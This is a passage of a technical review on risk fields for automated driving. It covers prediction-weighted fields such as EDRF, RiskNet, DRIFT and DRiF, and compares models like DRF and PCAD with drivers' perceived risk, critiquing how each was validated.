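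In one cut-in recorded in highD, the gap was large enough to avoid a crash without braking, so P-PDRF was close to zero, but the driver behind still braked. Wang and colleagues attribute the braking to perceived risk. To represent it, they extended the predicted distribution lengthwise by 5, 10 or 20 metres, and the risk stayed above zero throughout only with 20 metres. They left the choice of length for future research.

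### A ridge along every predicted path

Kolekar and colleagues' Driver's Risk Field follows the arc that the car would take if the driver held the steering wheel still. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *EDRF*, give each vehicle a similar ridge along every path that a network predicts for it, and add the ridges up:

$$DRP(x,y)=\sum_i p_i\,q\,(s_i-S_i)^2\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),\qquad \sigma_i=(b+k\bar\kappa_i)\,s_i+c$$

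Path i has probability p_i, length S_i and average curvature κ̄_i. The point (x, y) lies s_i metres along the path and d_i metres to the side. The risk is the sum multiplied by the virtual mass from the driving safety field.

The paths and their probabilities come from QCNet, an existing predictor with an average error of 0.62 metres on the Argoverse 2 dataset. The width of the ridge depends on constants set in advance (b = 0.04, k = 1 and c = 0.5), so a path has the same width however precisely the network can predict the vehicle's position on it. Jiang and colleagues treat the sum as a probability, but with their value of q, 0.0001, the ridge is higher than 1 at the vehicle whenever the path is longer than 100 metres.

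EDRF multiplies two vehicles' fields at each point and takes the highest product as the risk. The fields have no time coordinate, so two vehicles that cross the same spot five seconds apart can still produce a high value. The ego vehicle's field follows a single path and has a sharper cross-section because its motion is less uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the field in a few designed scenes. In one, the car ahead slows down, and braking has the lowest risk of the ego vehicle's nine candidate paths. They describe the validation as preliminary and did not compare EDRF with another measure or with real outcomes. *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (2024) also weights the cost of each predicted path by the path's probability, and uses the resulting map to plan the ego vehicle's motion.

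### A car that may or may not cut in

Suppose a predictor gives the third car of the motorway scene a 70 per cent chance of staying in its lane and a 30 per cent chance of cutting in. Cutting in would take four seconds, and at 27 m/s the car would travel 108 metres in that time. The table gives the field's value across the road at that distance, scaled so that a path with a probability of 100 per cent peaks at 1. The narrow field has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, while EDRF's formula gives a standard deviation of 4.8 metres.

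| Position across the road | Narrow, likeliest path only | Narrow, both paths | EDRF width, likeliest path only | EDRF width, both paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the car's own lane | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Line between the lanes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Middle of the ego vehicle's lane | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

In the narrow field, using only the most likely path removes all danger from the ego vehicle's lane, and would do so even if the chance of a cut-in were 49 per cent. With EDRF's width, using only that path makes little difference, because the ridge is so much wider than a lane that the ego vehicle's lane gets 0.77 even if the other car is certain to stay in its own lane. In slower traffic, the paths remain distinct, because the standard deviation twenty metres along a straight path is 1.3 metres and the middle of the next lane gets less than 3 per cent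 of the peak.

Errors in the path probabilities change the field in proportion. If the predictor gives the cut-in a probability of 10 per cent instead of the correct 30, the narrow field in the ego vehicle's lane is a third of what it should be. The effect of position errors depends on the field's width. If a predicted path is 1 metre too far to the side, the narrow field at the car's true position falls to 14 per cent of its peak, while the wide field falls only to 98 per cent. However, a planner can't use the wide field to tell which lane is safer.

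When warnings depend on a threshold, a moderate forecasting error can cause a missed warning. Suppose, with the crash energy of 1,575 joules from the earlier PDRF example, that a cut-in would lead to a collision with a probability of 0.8 and staying in lane would not lead to one. If the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of a cut-in, the risk is 378 joules, well above P-PDRF's threshold of 100. If it gives 5 per cent, the risk is 63 joules and there is no warning. Poor forecasts can even make a field worse than having none, as in RHP's test with constant-velocity forecasts.

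### Whether the path probabilities are right

Forecast probabilities are calibrated if events given a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that motion-prediction researchers have studied calibration far less than other aspects of uncertainty. Calibration is difficult because, as *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out, each recorded scene has only one real future. As a result, predictors often produce several nearly identical paths whose probabilities are hard to tell apart.

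Near-duplicate paths do little harm to a weighted sum, but they can cause errors in a model that uses only the most likely path. If a predictor splits the 70 per cent for staying in lane among three almost identical paths, each gets about 23 per cent, and the cut-in becomes the most likely single path at 30 per cent.

A low position error does not guarantee a useful field either. In tests on the ETH, HOTEL and ZARA datasets, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners succeeded more often when the predicted uncertainty was well calibrated, though their routes and travel times were somewhat longer. A fixed width like EDRF's also fits the errors poorly. According to *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), prediction errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group. The high-error group makes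 up 5.9 to 42.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy: adjusting a trained network's probabilities on separate data, penalising poor calibration during training, and estimating the uncertainty so that users know when to be cautious. The first would suit P-PDRF, whose manoeuvre probabilities need correcting for how often drivers actually change lanes.

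### RiskNet

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskNet*, combine a predictor with an "interaction field" based on crash energy. For ego vehicle i and road user j, at a distance r, the risk is

$$F=\frac{\alpha}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\,k_j\,C_j\,\frac{m_i m_j}{m_i+m_j}\,|\mathbf{v}_i-\mathbf{v}_j|^2$$

The factor k_j, between 0 and 1, reflects how dangerous that type of road user is, and C_j covers surroundings such as speed limits and traffic lights. The direction factor is

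$$\alpha=\frac{v_0+v_i\cos\theta}{v_0-v_j\cos\theta}\;e^{-\beta\sin^2\theta}$$

Its first part is based on the Doppler effect, as in the driving safety field, and never drops below zero. The second part reduces the risk from the side.

Like PDRF, this formula assigns no risk to a car following closely at the same speed. The direction factor also has a problem as printed, because Liu and colleagues define θ as the angle between the two velocities. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and v₀ is 45 m/s, the value used in the driving safety field. A car ahead travelling at 27 m/s gets a factor of 4.2, while one at the same distance travelling at 33 m/s gets 6.3. The crash energies are equal, so the car pulling away gets a risk score 50 per cent higher. The accompanying text describes the opposite pattern, so the printed definition of the angle may be a mistake.

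The predictor is a graph neural network in which each vehicle is a node connected to the vehicles it interacts with. At each past moment, a node updates its memory from its own motion and its neighbours' states, using gates like those of an LSTM. Attention then selects the relevant parts of the history. The network uses these to generate inputs for a model of the vehicle's motion, and a step from the extended Kalman filter calculates how the position uncertainty grows. The output is a set of paths, each with a probability and an uncertainty at every moment.

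RiskNet calculates F for each path, weights it by the path's probability, and sums over all road users and future moments. These formulas do not use the position uncertainties, so the danger spreads only where the predicted paths differ. They also replace a vehicle's velocity at each future moment with its average velocity from the present to that moment. If the car ahead brakes steadily from 20 m/s to a standstill in four seconds, its average velocity is 10 m/s. For an ego vehicle still travelling at 20 m/s, this halves the calculated relative speed and reduces the crash energy to a quarter of its true value, however accurate the predicted positions are.

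Liu and colleagues used highD and two other German drone datasets, inD (junctions) and rounD (roundabouts). They report an ADE of 0.44 metres and an FDE of 1.35 metres, but do not compare the predictor with others. In two scenes, they compare risk maps built from several paths with maps built from one. When a fast car approached a junction from a side road, the multi-path map showed danger over a wider area. When a car accelerated from behind to merge ahead of the ego vehicle, the multi-path map showed several danger spots, while the single-path map showed only the predicted path.

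RiskNet was compared with TTC, time headway (the gap in seconds to the car in front), a set of formal safe-distance rules called RSS, and an earlier risk field. When the ego car tried to change lanes, TTC and time headway missed a slow car in the target lane, while RiskNet showed a high risk throughout. When a car cut in from the right in front of a truck, RiskNet's risk level rose before the car entered the truck's lane. In the last scene, a faster car overtook the ego car and cut in, and RiskNet again responded earlier than the others.

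Liu and colleagues conclude that RiskNet is more accurate than the other measures, but they show the comparison only as coloured timelines for these three scenes. A measure that always signalled danger would have done equally well. They also did not test RiskNet without its predictor, so the earlier warnings may come only from using a field that covers every direction.

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested both EDRF and RiskNet on recordings from German motorway ramps, roundabouts and junctions. They measured how often a real lane change led to a place with a lower risk value, and how long before a hazardous event the field passed a threshold.

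| Field | Lane changes towards lower risk | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Three fields without memory | 62–71% | Not defined |
| EDRF | 78% | 0.27 s |
| RiskNet | 82% | 0.36 s |
| DRIFT | 89% | 0.62 s |

DRIFT does not use a learned predictor. It treats risk somewhat like dye in a river. Vehicles, hidden areas and merging zones release risk, which the traffic flow carries downstream as it spreads out and fades. Adding the downstream flow to a version that only spread the risk raised the lead time from 0.18 to 0.53 seconds, so a field can give earlier warnings without predicting individual paths. DRIFT's ranking against rival models is less certain, because the rivals' results come from DRIFT's own runs and DRIFT does not report how many lane changes were tested. It also omits a simple baseline, such as how often drivers moved to the lane with the larger gap.

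### Training a network on a hand-designed field

Before testing automated cars, engineers search large collections of recordings for dangerous scenes. Computing a detailed risk field for every frame is slow, so Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, trained a network to predict the field's values from past motion.

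The training labels come from a modified Driver's Risk Field multiplied by a map of costs. The modified field has a limited height, and its length grows with speed. The cost of another vehicle with mass M is

$$C_{ij}=w_bC_{base}+w_a\ln\left(1+\tfrac12M|\mathbf{v}_j|^2\right)+w_r\ln\left(1+\tfrac14M|\mathbf{v}_j-\mathbf{v}_i|^2\right)$$

The constant first term keeps the cost above zero when both vehicles are stationary. The logarithms strongly reduce the influence of speed. For a 1,400 kg car, increasing the relative speed from 3 to 30 m/s multiplies the kinetic energy by 100 but raises the last logarithm only from 8.1 to 12.7. The cost is greatest inside the vehicle's outline and decreases smoothly outside it.

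The network receives the past motion of all vehicles and a detailed map, but no risk values. One branch of its decoder predicts future risk and the other predicts the vehicles' paths. In cross-attention, the path branch supplies the queries and the risk branch supplies the keys and values. The risk output does not pass through this step, so cross-attention can improve that output only by changing what the shared parts of the network learn.

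Xiong and colleagues trained the network on INTERACTION, a dataset of merging traffic, junctions and roundabouts in several countries. They then tested it on FLUID, which was recorded at busy urban junctions and includes risk labels. The baselines were PODAR, time headway, post-encroachment time (the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it) and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts dangerous samples first.

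| Method | AUC | Average precision | Dangerous samples in top 100 | Dangerous samples in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 0.601 | 67 | 584 |
| Deceleration needed | 0.493 | 0.615 | 72 | 593 |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 0.777 | 98 | 732 |
| PODAR | 0.726 | 0.785 | 89 | 768 |
| Network without cross-attention | 0.749 | 0.790 | 93 | 768 |
| Full network | 0.792 | 0.825 | 95 | 799 |

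The network had the best overall ranking, although time headway was slightly better for the top 100. Post-encroachment time, whose AUC is no better than guessing, had an average precision of 0.60. Since a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of dangerous samples, about 60 per cent of the samples were probably dangerous, and picking 1,000 at random would have found roughly 600 dangerous ones. Dangerous scenes are far rarer in ordinary recordings, so the network's top 1,000 would contain many more harmless ones.

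### What such a network can correct

A network trained on a risk field can improve on it by learning which risks usually follow from a given situation. Xiong and colleagues computed the labels along the vehicles' real future paths, but the network receives only the past, so it has to learn this pattern. Suppose 30 per cent of cars in some situation cut in, and the field's later value is 10 if they do and 1 if they don't. A network with a single output that minimises the squared error will predict the average, 3.7. It thus learns to weight the outcomes by their probability, which EDRF and RiskNet do explicitly. Random errors in the labels, such as those from noisy tracking, also tend to average out.

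The loss function affects how much weight rare danger gets. Xiong and colleagues use a smooth absolute error, which in its standard form is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones. In the same example, this loss is lowest at a prediction of 1.4, much closer to the harmless case. Their network can partly avoid the problem because it predicts a separate risk for each possible path, and training corrects only the risk for the path that ends closest to where the real one ended. They do not specify how they combine these risks into one score for the scene.

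Systematic errors in the field remain because the network is trained to reproduce them. For example, the cost formula gives the same value whether two cars approach or separate at a given relative speed, so the network isn't trained to distinguish the two cases unless the rest of the label does. Predicting paths as a second task may help the network represent the traffic better, but it doesn't change the risk values the network has to match.

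Xiong and colleagues do not report how the network compares with the original field on the FLUID labels, so it is unknown whether the network corrects more errors than it adds. The network takes 38 milliseconds per frame, but they do not give the time for computing the field, so how much time the network saves is also unknown.

### Ranking places instead of scoring them

A formula may be right about which of two places is more dangerous even if its numbers are wrong. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in DRiF, an end-to-end driving model, in which one network turns camera and laser-scanner data into a path for the car. The team includes Wang Jianqiang, whose group developed the driving safety field.

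For each training frame, a program samples 300 points on the road. Half of them are near the likely paths and possible conflicts, and the rest are random points on lanes that the car can reach. The program sorts points into three classes, in descending order of danger:

- Overlap risk: the ego vehicle and another road user would be there at the same time.
- Corridor risk: their paths conflict there at different times.
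- Occupancy risk: another road user will be there.

When the program compares two points, the one in the higher class is riskier. Within a class, the point with the higher score is riskier, unless the scores are nearly equal. The class thresholds come from the driving safety field. If the network predicts risks r_i and r_j for the two points, the loss is

$$L=\max\left[0,\;\gamma-y_{ij}(r_i-r_j)\right]$$

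where y_ij is 1 if point i is riskier and −1 if point j is. With γ = 1 and predicted risks of 0.4 for the riskier point and 0.1 for the safer one, the loss is 0.7. It falls to zero once the riskier point is at least 1 higher.

Ranking removes errors of scale, as long as the thresholds and the margin for near-equal scores are scaled too. But if the formula ranks a harmless place above a dangerous one, the network still learns the wrong order. The fixed order of the classes adds another assumption, because a point that barely counts as overlap outranks even the most serious corridor conflict.

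The drawback is that the predicted values have no common scale across scenes, because the loss only compares points within the same frame. Adding 5 to every value in a frame would not change the loss. Even a quiet road has a riskiest point, and a warning system couldn't use values trained with this loss alone to determine whether that point is dangerous. Labels based on the order of events in a real conflict, like some of those for Li and colleagues' network, could correct a formula's errors because they don't depend on it.

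DRiF produces its risk map and plans the car's path from the same internal representation of the road, but the planner does not use the map itself. The risk labels can therefore affect driving only by changing that representation. An engineer can inspect the risk map, but editing it would not change the car's path.

### DRiF on Bench2Drive

Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The model controls the car throughout, so its mistakes affect what happens next. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The strongest baseline was TransFuser++ (TF++), an end-to-end model. The expert is a rule-based program.

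| Model | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 97.02 | 92.27% | 3.64% |
| TF++, one frame | 84.41 | 69.09% | 20.45% |
| DRiF, one frame | 85.21 | 67.27% | 25.45% |
| TF++, four frames | 85.65 | 69.09% | 22.73% |
| DRiF, four frames | 88.78 | 75.91% | 15.91% |

With four frames of input, DRiF completed 167 routes successfully, 15 more than TF++, and collided on 35 routes, compared with 50 for TF++. With one frame, it successfully completed four fewer routes than TF++ and collided on 11 more. This may be because a single frame contains little information about other road users' speeds, which largely determine future conflicts. Tian and colleagues report one result per model and don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference in either direction.

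All the ablations use four frames:

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Full DRiF | 88.78 | 75.91% |
| Absolute scores instead of ranking | 85.41 | 70.45% |
| Occupancy risk only | 86.29 | 70.45% |
| Overlap and corridor risk only | 87.77 | 72.73% |
| Without the road-map task | 83.23 | 60.00% |
| Without the risk task | 62.40 | 45.45% |

The comparison with absolute scores is the most useful because both versions take their labels from the same kind of hand-designed rules. Training on the scores gave about the same result as TF++, while ranking raised the driving score by 3.4 points and the number of successful routes by 12. This supports the idea that the order of the values is more reliable than their size, at least in a simulator and for the three kinds of risk the labels cover.

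The last row should not count as evidence for the risk field. Without the risk task, DRiF still learns to plan a path and recognise the road, yet its driving score is 23 points below that of TF++, which has no risk task either. Removing the task must have disrupted the training in some other way, so most of the 26-point gap to the full model probably has little to do with risk.

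## Where risk fields differ from what drivers perceive

Researchers make three claims about risk fields: that a field predicts what drivers do, that its values rise and fall with the danger drivers report, and, most ambitiously, that its formula describes how drivers come to feel that danger. A field that predicts behaviour very well can still misrepresent what drivers perceive.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 50 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. A model with exact measurements divides the gap by the closing speed and gets a time to collision (TTC) of 5 seconds. In the driver's view, the car fills an angle of 0.036 radians, which grows by 0.0072 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate also gives 5 seconds, so a driver who brakes when this ratio falls to 5 doesn't need to know the distance or the closing speed. The model would predict this driver's braking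 perfectly, even though the driver never divides distance by speed.

Ratings would not show which account is right, because the reported danger would rise at the same moments under either. Only an experiment in which the two accounts predict different behaviour can do that. Another driver, who brakes when the image grows by 0.0072 radians per second, whatever its size, would also brake for the car at 50 metres, but for a lorry 2.5 metres wide at 59 metres. The difference would not appear in recordings of identical cars approached at the same speed.

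### Eight drivers on a test track

Kolekar and colleagues tested the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) against drivers' behaviour and reported danger at a Nissan test track in Japan. Eight male Nissan test drivers, average age 44, manually drove an electric car for five laps. On another day, they rode in the same car for twelve automated laps. The track had nine sectors with bends, one with a van parked just outside the lane, and two with right-angle intersections.

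For the manual laps, Kolekar and colleagues calculated how much the driver's steering had lowered the DRF value and compared this with the steering angle. They did the same for slowing down, measured as the drop from the driver's top speed on that lap. The correlation averaged 0.69 for steering (0.62 to 0.75 across drivers) and 0.64 for speed (0.52 to 0.77). Drivers slowed down earlier than the model predicted, which Kolekar and colleagues attribute to its look-ahead time of only 3 seconds.

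Part of this agreement is built in, because the reductions in risk are calculated from the driver's own steering and speed. When the driver holds the wheel straight, the steering angle and the reduction from steering are both zero. Likewise, when the car is at its top speed for the lap, the amount of slowing and the reduction from slowing are both zero. A stricter test would predict the driver's actions without using them as inputs.

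During the automated laps, drivers had to be able to take over at any time, so Nissan's safety rules prohibited a hand-held or foot-operated rating device. The drivers commented aloud instead. Kolekar and colleagues counted a sector as risky if the driver complained of danger or discomfort there or took over the controls. They then grouped the sectors by their highest DRF value, calculated the share of risky sectors in each group, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages.

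The curve, which has four free constants, fits the 14 averages for the bends with an r-squared of 0.98 and the 8 averages for the parked van with an r-squared of 0.59. Averaging removes most of the variation in individual reactions, so these figures don't measure how much of that variation the field explains. Still, the share of risky bends rose from about zero at the lowest DRF values to nearly one at the highest, as it should if the field reflects felt danger.

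The field's value also depended on more than how sharp a bend was. It was low at the sharpest bend because the automated car slowed down, and high at a gentler one because the car passed close to the kerb. Many of the drivers' complaints were also about the kerb, so distance to the kerb alone might have worked almost as well, but Kolekar and colleagues did not test it.

The results at intersections were inconclusive because the DRF value never exceeded 1,000 there, so the study could not show how drivers react to high values. Yet five of the eight drivers complained or took over when the value was in the lowest group. Kolekar and colleagues suggest this happened because the DRF generally works poorly at junctions, where open road lowers its value even though drivers expect traffic.

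Kolekar and colleagues fitted one set of DRF parameters to five laps by a test driver and used it for all eight participants. The correlations are more convincing because the field wasn't tuned to each participant. But the study can't show how much the field differs between people, although Kolekar and colleagues describe the parameters as specific to each individual.

### Risk as the difficulty of avoiding a collision

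The DRF multiplies a probability by a cost. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2024) starts instead from Fuller's theory that the feeling of risk reflects how difficult the driving task is. Its model, PCAD (potential collision avoidance difficulty), calculates the smallest change in velocity that would take the ego vehicle off a collision course.

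To recognise a collision course, PCAD uses looming. If another vehicle gets closer while staying in the same direction as seen from the ego vehicle, the two will collide. Because vehicles have width, the model checks their corners and tests whether the other vehicle's image spreads to both sides. It then searches a grid of possible ego velocities for the nearest safe one:

$$R=\lVert\mathbf{v}_{safe}-\mathbf{v}_{s}\rVert\cdot\left(\frac{|\mathbf{v}_{s}|}{v_{ref}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

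Here **v**_s is the ego vehicle's velocity and **v**_safe is the nearest velocity that avoids the collision. The last factor raises the risk at high speed, when a crash would do more harm. (The 2024 version also has a factor for the vehicles' masses, which He and colleagues set to 1.)

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 16.7 m/s and a car 50 metres ahead travels at 8.3 m/s. If both are 1.8 metres wide, the driver could avoid a collision by slowing down by 8.3 m/s or by moving sideways at 0.3 m/s, which would clear the other car in the six seconds before impact. PCAD uses the smaller change in velocity as the avoidance difficulty. At a gap of 10 metres, the smallest change is about 1.5 m/s, so the difficulty is five times as high. But the calculation includes only one other vehicle, so it gives the sideways move a low difficulty even if a lorry is in the next lane.

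When both cars travel at the same speed, the difficulty is zero at any gap because the driver does not need to change anything. He and colleagues therefore add an imagined velocity that points each vehicle towards the other, representing the chance that the other driver brakes suddenly or that the ego vehicle's own control is imprecise. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, leaving out this velocity lowered the adjusted R² from 0.90 to 0.58 on one dataset and to 0.81 on another.

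The first dataset comes from a simulator in which people supervised an automated car. In 18 kinds of event, another car merged ahead and braked, and the participants rated the risk from 0 to 10 afterwards, giving 414 ratings. The second dataset consists of about 2,500 responses from the 77-obstacle experiment by Kolekar et al., rescaled to the same range. He et al. compared PCAD with three other models: the DRF; PPDRF, a version of PDRF adapted to perceived risk; and RPR, a regression formula that uses only the gap and the other car's acceleration.

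Each cell in the table gives the adjusted R² for the average rating of each kind of event, followed by the RMSE, in points, for individual ratings. The last two columns give the results when the parameters came from the other dataset.

| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, obstacle parameters | Obstacles, merging parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 0.90 / 2.25 | 0.90 / 2.27 | 0.79 / 2.37 | 0.90 / 2.28 |
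| RPR | 0.90 / 2.18 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.88 / 7.72 | 0.38 / 3.20 |
| PPDRF | 0.90 / 2.76 | 0.50 / 3.34 | 0.20 / 4.86 | 0.11 / 3.48 |
| DRF | 0.67 / 2.58 | 0.90 / 2.17 | 0.00 / 5.14 | 0.42 / 3.19 |

RPR and the DRF each had the smallest errors on the data used to develop them. PCAD was nearly as accurate on both datasets and was the only model that transferred well in both directions. However, the transfer from obstacles to merging tests only part of PCAD, because data on stationary obstacles could set only two of its seven parameters. PPDRF is at an even greater disadvantage in the transfers because it uses different formulas for moving and stationary objects.

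The fitted look-ahead time of the DRF was 1.2 seconds for merging and 8.1 seconds for obstacles, compared with 3 seconds on the Nissan track. At the speeds driven, the field reaches 33 metres in the merging experiment and 203 metres in the obstacle experiment. This almost sevenfold difference in look-ahead time suggests that it is not a stable property of human perception. The DRF also fitted the merging data best when He and colleagues kept its speed input at the initial value while the car braked, so that the field did not shrink as the car slowed down.

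PCAD's parameters also raise doubts about how well it describes perception. He and colleagues conclude that perceived risk varies with acceleration, and PCAD represents this by adjusting each vehicle's perceived speed by its acceleration multiplied by a fitted time. For the other vehicle, that time is 0.01 seconds, so even braking at 8 m/s² changes its perceived speed by only 0.08 m/s. When that vehicle brakes, the fitted model therefore responds almost entirely to the resulting loss of speed.

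PCAD can produce a risk value for every moment, but He and colleagues validated only its values for whole events. Their participants also pressed a sensor on the steering wheel to show how risk changed over time. They pressed it in much the same pattern whatever was happening, so He and colleagues did not use the timing of the presses.

### Ratings from 2,164 people

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected far more data, with 141,628 usable ratings from 2,164 people. Participants watched online videos of an automated car on a simulated motorway and, after each six-second clip, rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. The 105 scripted events were of four types: a car ahead braking hard, a car merging and then braking, a car changing lanes towards the automated car, and the automated car merging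 into dense traffic.

One rating per clip does not show when the feeling of danger rose and fell. He, Li and colleagues inferred a curve of perceived danger over time by assuming that each scripted action, such as the start of braking, causes a quick rise and a slower decline. They took the shapes of the rise and decline from continuous ratings in a separate simulator study, and set the height of each rise so that the curve's peak within each clip matched the rating. In nine simulator events not used to set the shapes, the average RMSE between the inferred curves and participants' continuous ratings was 0.29 points.

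The researchers then tested three models on events that they had left out of the fitting.

| Model | RMSE on events left out |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.51 points |
| PCAD | 1.62 points |
| DRF | 2.12 points |

The network used 36 measurements of the vehicles' motion. Holding out whole events prevents it from recognising moments it has already seen in training. Yang and colleagues' video-rating experiment does not rule out such recognition. The network also coped with new types of event, as the median error was between 0.42 and 0.55 points on whichever of the four types He, Li and colleagues left out of training.

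The comparison still favours the network in two ways. It has about a million adjustable weights, while PCAD and the DRF have only a few parameters each. It also has a form of memory, because some of its inputs are averages over five seconds. This helps because the inferred curves are constructed to decline slowly, and a formula that uses only present positions and motion can't easily reproduce a decline that continues after the danger has passed. Testing a version of PCAD or the DRF whose output fades slowly would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

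If the simulator participants pressed their rating device out of habit, as those in the PCAD experiment did, the shapes of the curves partly reflect how people use such a device. He, Li and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about the exact timing of peaks within a clip.

In one clip from the study, the automated car followed another closely, and in a second, the car ahead braked suddenly. The inferred peaks were similar, at 5.4 and 5.1 points, but the average over the clip was 5.4 points for close following and only 2.8 for sudden braking. People can evidently feel constant danger while following closely. PDRF and the objective part of Zuo and colleagues' composite field do not capture this danger at all when the two speeds are equal, which supports having a separate term for nearness.

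### Exact positions and rough estimates

A risk field takes exact distances and speeds as input, while a driver has to judge them by eye. On the Nissan track, Kolekar and colleagues located the car to within 5 centimetres by satellite and took the road edges from a detailed map. An explicit assumption of RPR is that drivers can estimate position, speed and acceleration accurately.

Misjudging a distance can have a large effect on the risk value. In the subjective formula with a scale of 10 metres and an exponent of 2, a car 10 metres ahead has a value of 0.37. If the driver believes it is 12 metres ahead, the matching value is 0.24, about a third lower. Fitting the formula to ratings can correct for an error that is always the same, because the fitted scale will be shorter or longer to compensate, but not for errors that change with darkness, rain or the size of the other vehicle.

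PCAD partly addresses this difference because looming depends on the direction and growth of an image, which a driver can see. But the published model calculates looming from the simulator's exact positions and velocities. Its imagined velocities represent uncertainty about what the vehicles will do, not measured errors in perception. A more direct test would ask drivers to estimate the gap, then compare how well the true and estimated gaps predict their ratings.

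### Vehicles that the driver has not seen

Drone recordings such as highD show every vehicle on the road, including those a driver has missed in the mirror or can't see behind a lorry. A field built from these recordings assigns a risk to all of them, but a driver can't feel threatened by a car they haven't noticed. A driver may also slow down for a car that could be behind a parked lorry, while the field shows no risk there if the space is empty.

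The DRIFT model by Wang and colleagues addresses this second error. Its risk R changes over time according to

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(D\nabla R)-\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{v}R)+Q-\lambda R$$

The terms on the right represent spreading, flow at the traffic's velocity **v**, new risk from sources Q, and fading at a rate λ. With the standard λ of 0.15 per second, risk with no new source halves every 4.6 seconds.

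DRIFT computes which part of the road a large vehicle hides from the ego vehicle and adds risk within this shadow based on the chance that another vehicle will emerge. The risk fades more slowly and can build up while the shadow grows. It fades faster when the shadow shrinks, so that it does not linger over road that has turned out to be empty.

In the tests, DRIFT responded to a shadow after 0.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.65 for RiskNet and 0.82 for EDRF. Without the link between fading and the shadow, DRIFT took 0.62 seconds. Hidden areas raised the number of near-collisions by 1.4 per cent with DRIFT, 3.5 per cent with RiskNet and 4.7 per cent with EDRF. Wang and colleagues selected test periods in which a heavy vehicle was up to 90 metres ahead and 18 metres to the side, but that vehicle may not always have been hiding anyone.

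Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, train a network to predict the risk from hidden areas. They place imaginary vehicles in the hidden lanes of real recordings, and a generative model steers these vehicles into conflict with the ego vehicle. The network learns to predict the resulting risk from the visible area and the road map. A planner using this risk map improved the lowest TTC by 0.78 times and the average TTC by 1.67 times over an existing method for hidden areas.

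Both models make a planner more careful, but neither study included a survey of what drivers expected behind the lorry. Jia and colleagues train on hidden vehicles that seek a conflict, which most drivers would probably consider unlikely. DRIFT clears a shadow's risk within a fraction of a second, but a driver's unease may take longer to fade. Neither model handles a car that the sensors detect but the driver has overlooked, for example in a blind spot. That would require data on where the driver has been looking.

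### Looking and expecting

A driver's expectations affect how dangerous an object seems. He and colleagues point out in their preprint that the sudden appearance of the blocks in the 77-obstacle experiment must have raised the perceived risk. A field fitted to these responses may therefore exaggerate the danger of a parked car that the driver has been watching for ten seconds. At the Nissan intersections, by contrast, drivers were uneasy because they expected traffic that was not there.

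The large rating study suggests that the importance of each cue also changes during an event. He, Li and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a network's prediction among its inputs, to compare two groups of cues. Conflict cues include closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, while stability cues include distance and the automated car's own speed. At medium risk, conflict cues accounted for 43 per cent of the total while the risk was steady and 58 per cent while it was rising. At high risk, the corresponding shares were 40 and 59 per cent. As the risk fell, stability cues became more important.

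If people weigh cues in this way, the same gap could feel different before and after the worst moment. A field without memory can reproduce this only if the present positions and speeds indicate the phase of the event. But Shapley values describe how the network makes its predictions, and He, Li and colleagues caution that they are not direct evidence about the brain. The pattern may also come partly from the shape of the inferred curves, which by construction are still high once the braking is over and the closing speed has dropped, so the network has to rely on other inputs to predict them.

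DRIFT includes a simple form of expectation. It gives merging zones a small constant source of risk even when they are empty, and a stronger one when vehicles are present. A similar term could correct the DRF's low values at intersections, but it would be the same whether or not the driver knows the junction.

### Differences between people

The table of PCAD results gives indirect evidence of how much people's ratings differ. PCAD closely matched the average rating for each kind of event (R² = 0.90), but its typical error for an individual rating was more than 2 points out of 10. Some of that error comes from people rating the same event differently, and some from individuals rating inconsistently.

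The original version of RPR includes two personal traits, gender and years of holding a licence. At the same gap and braking, women's ratings were 0.47 points higher than men's, and each year with a licence lowered the rating by 0.038 points, or 0.76 points over twenty years. By comparison, halving the smallest gap during the event raised the rating by 1.7 points. Gender and experience thus explain only a small part of the disagreement, and a field with the same parameters for everyone does not account for that part.

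One approach is to infer a driver's character from recorded behaviour, as *Minds on the Move* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does in the Cognitive-Informed Transformer, which predicts vehicle paths. The model's "Perceived Safety" module combines a numerical assessment of the scene's risk with a profile of each driver's behaviour, so the same scene can count as more or less safe for different drivers. An earlier version, *A Cognitive-Driven Trajectory Prediction Model for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Autonomy Environment* (2024), uses the same combination.

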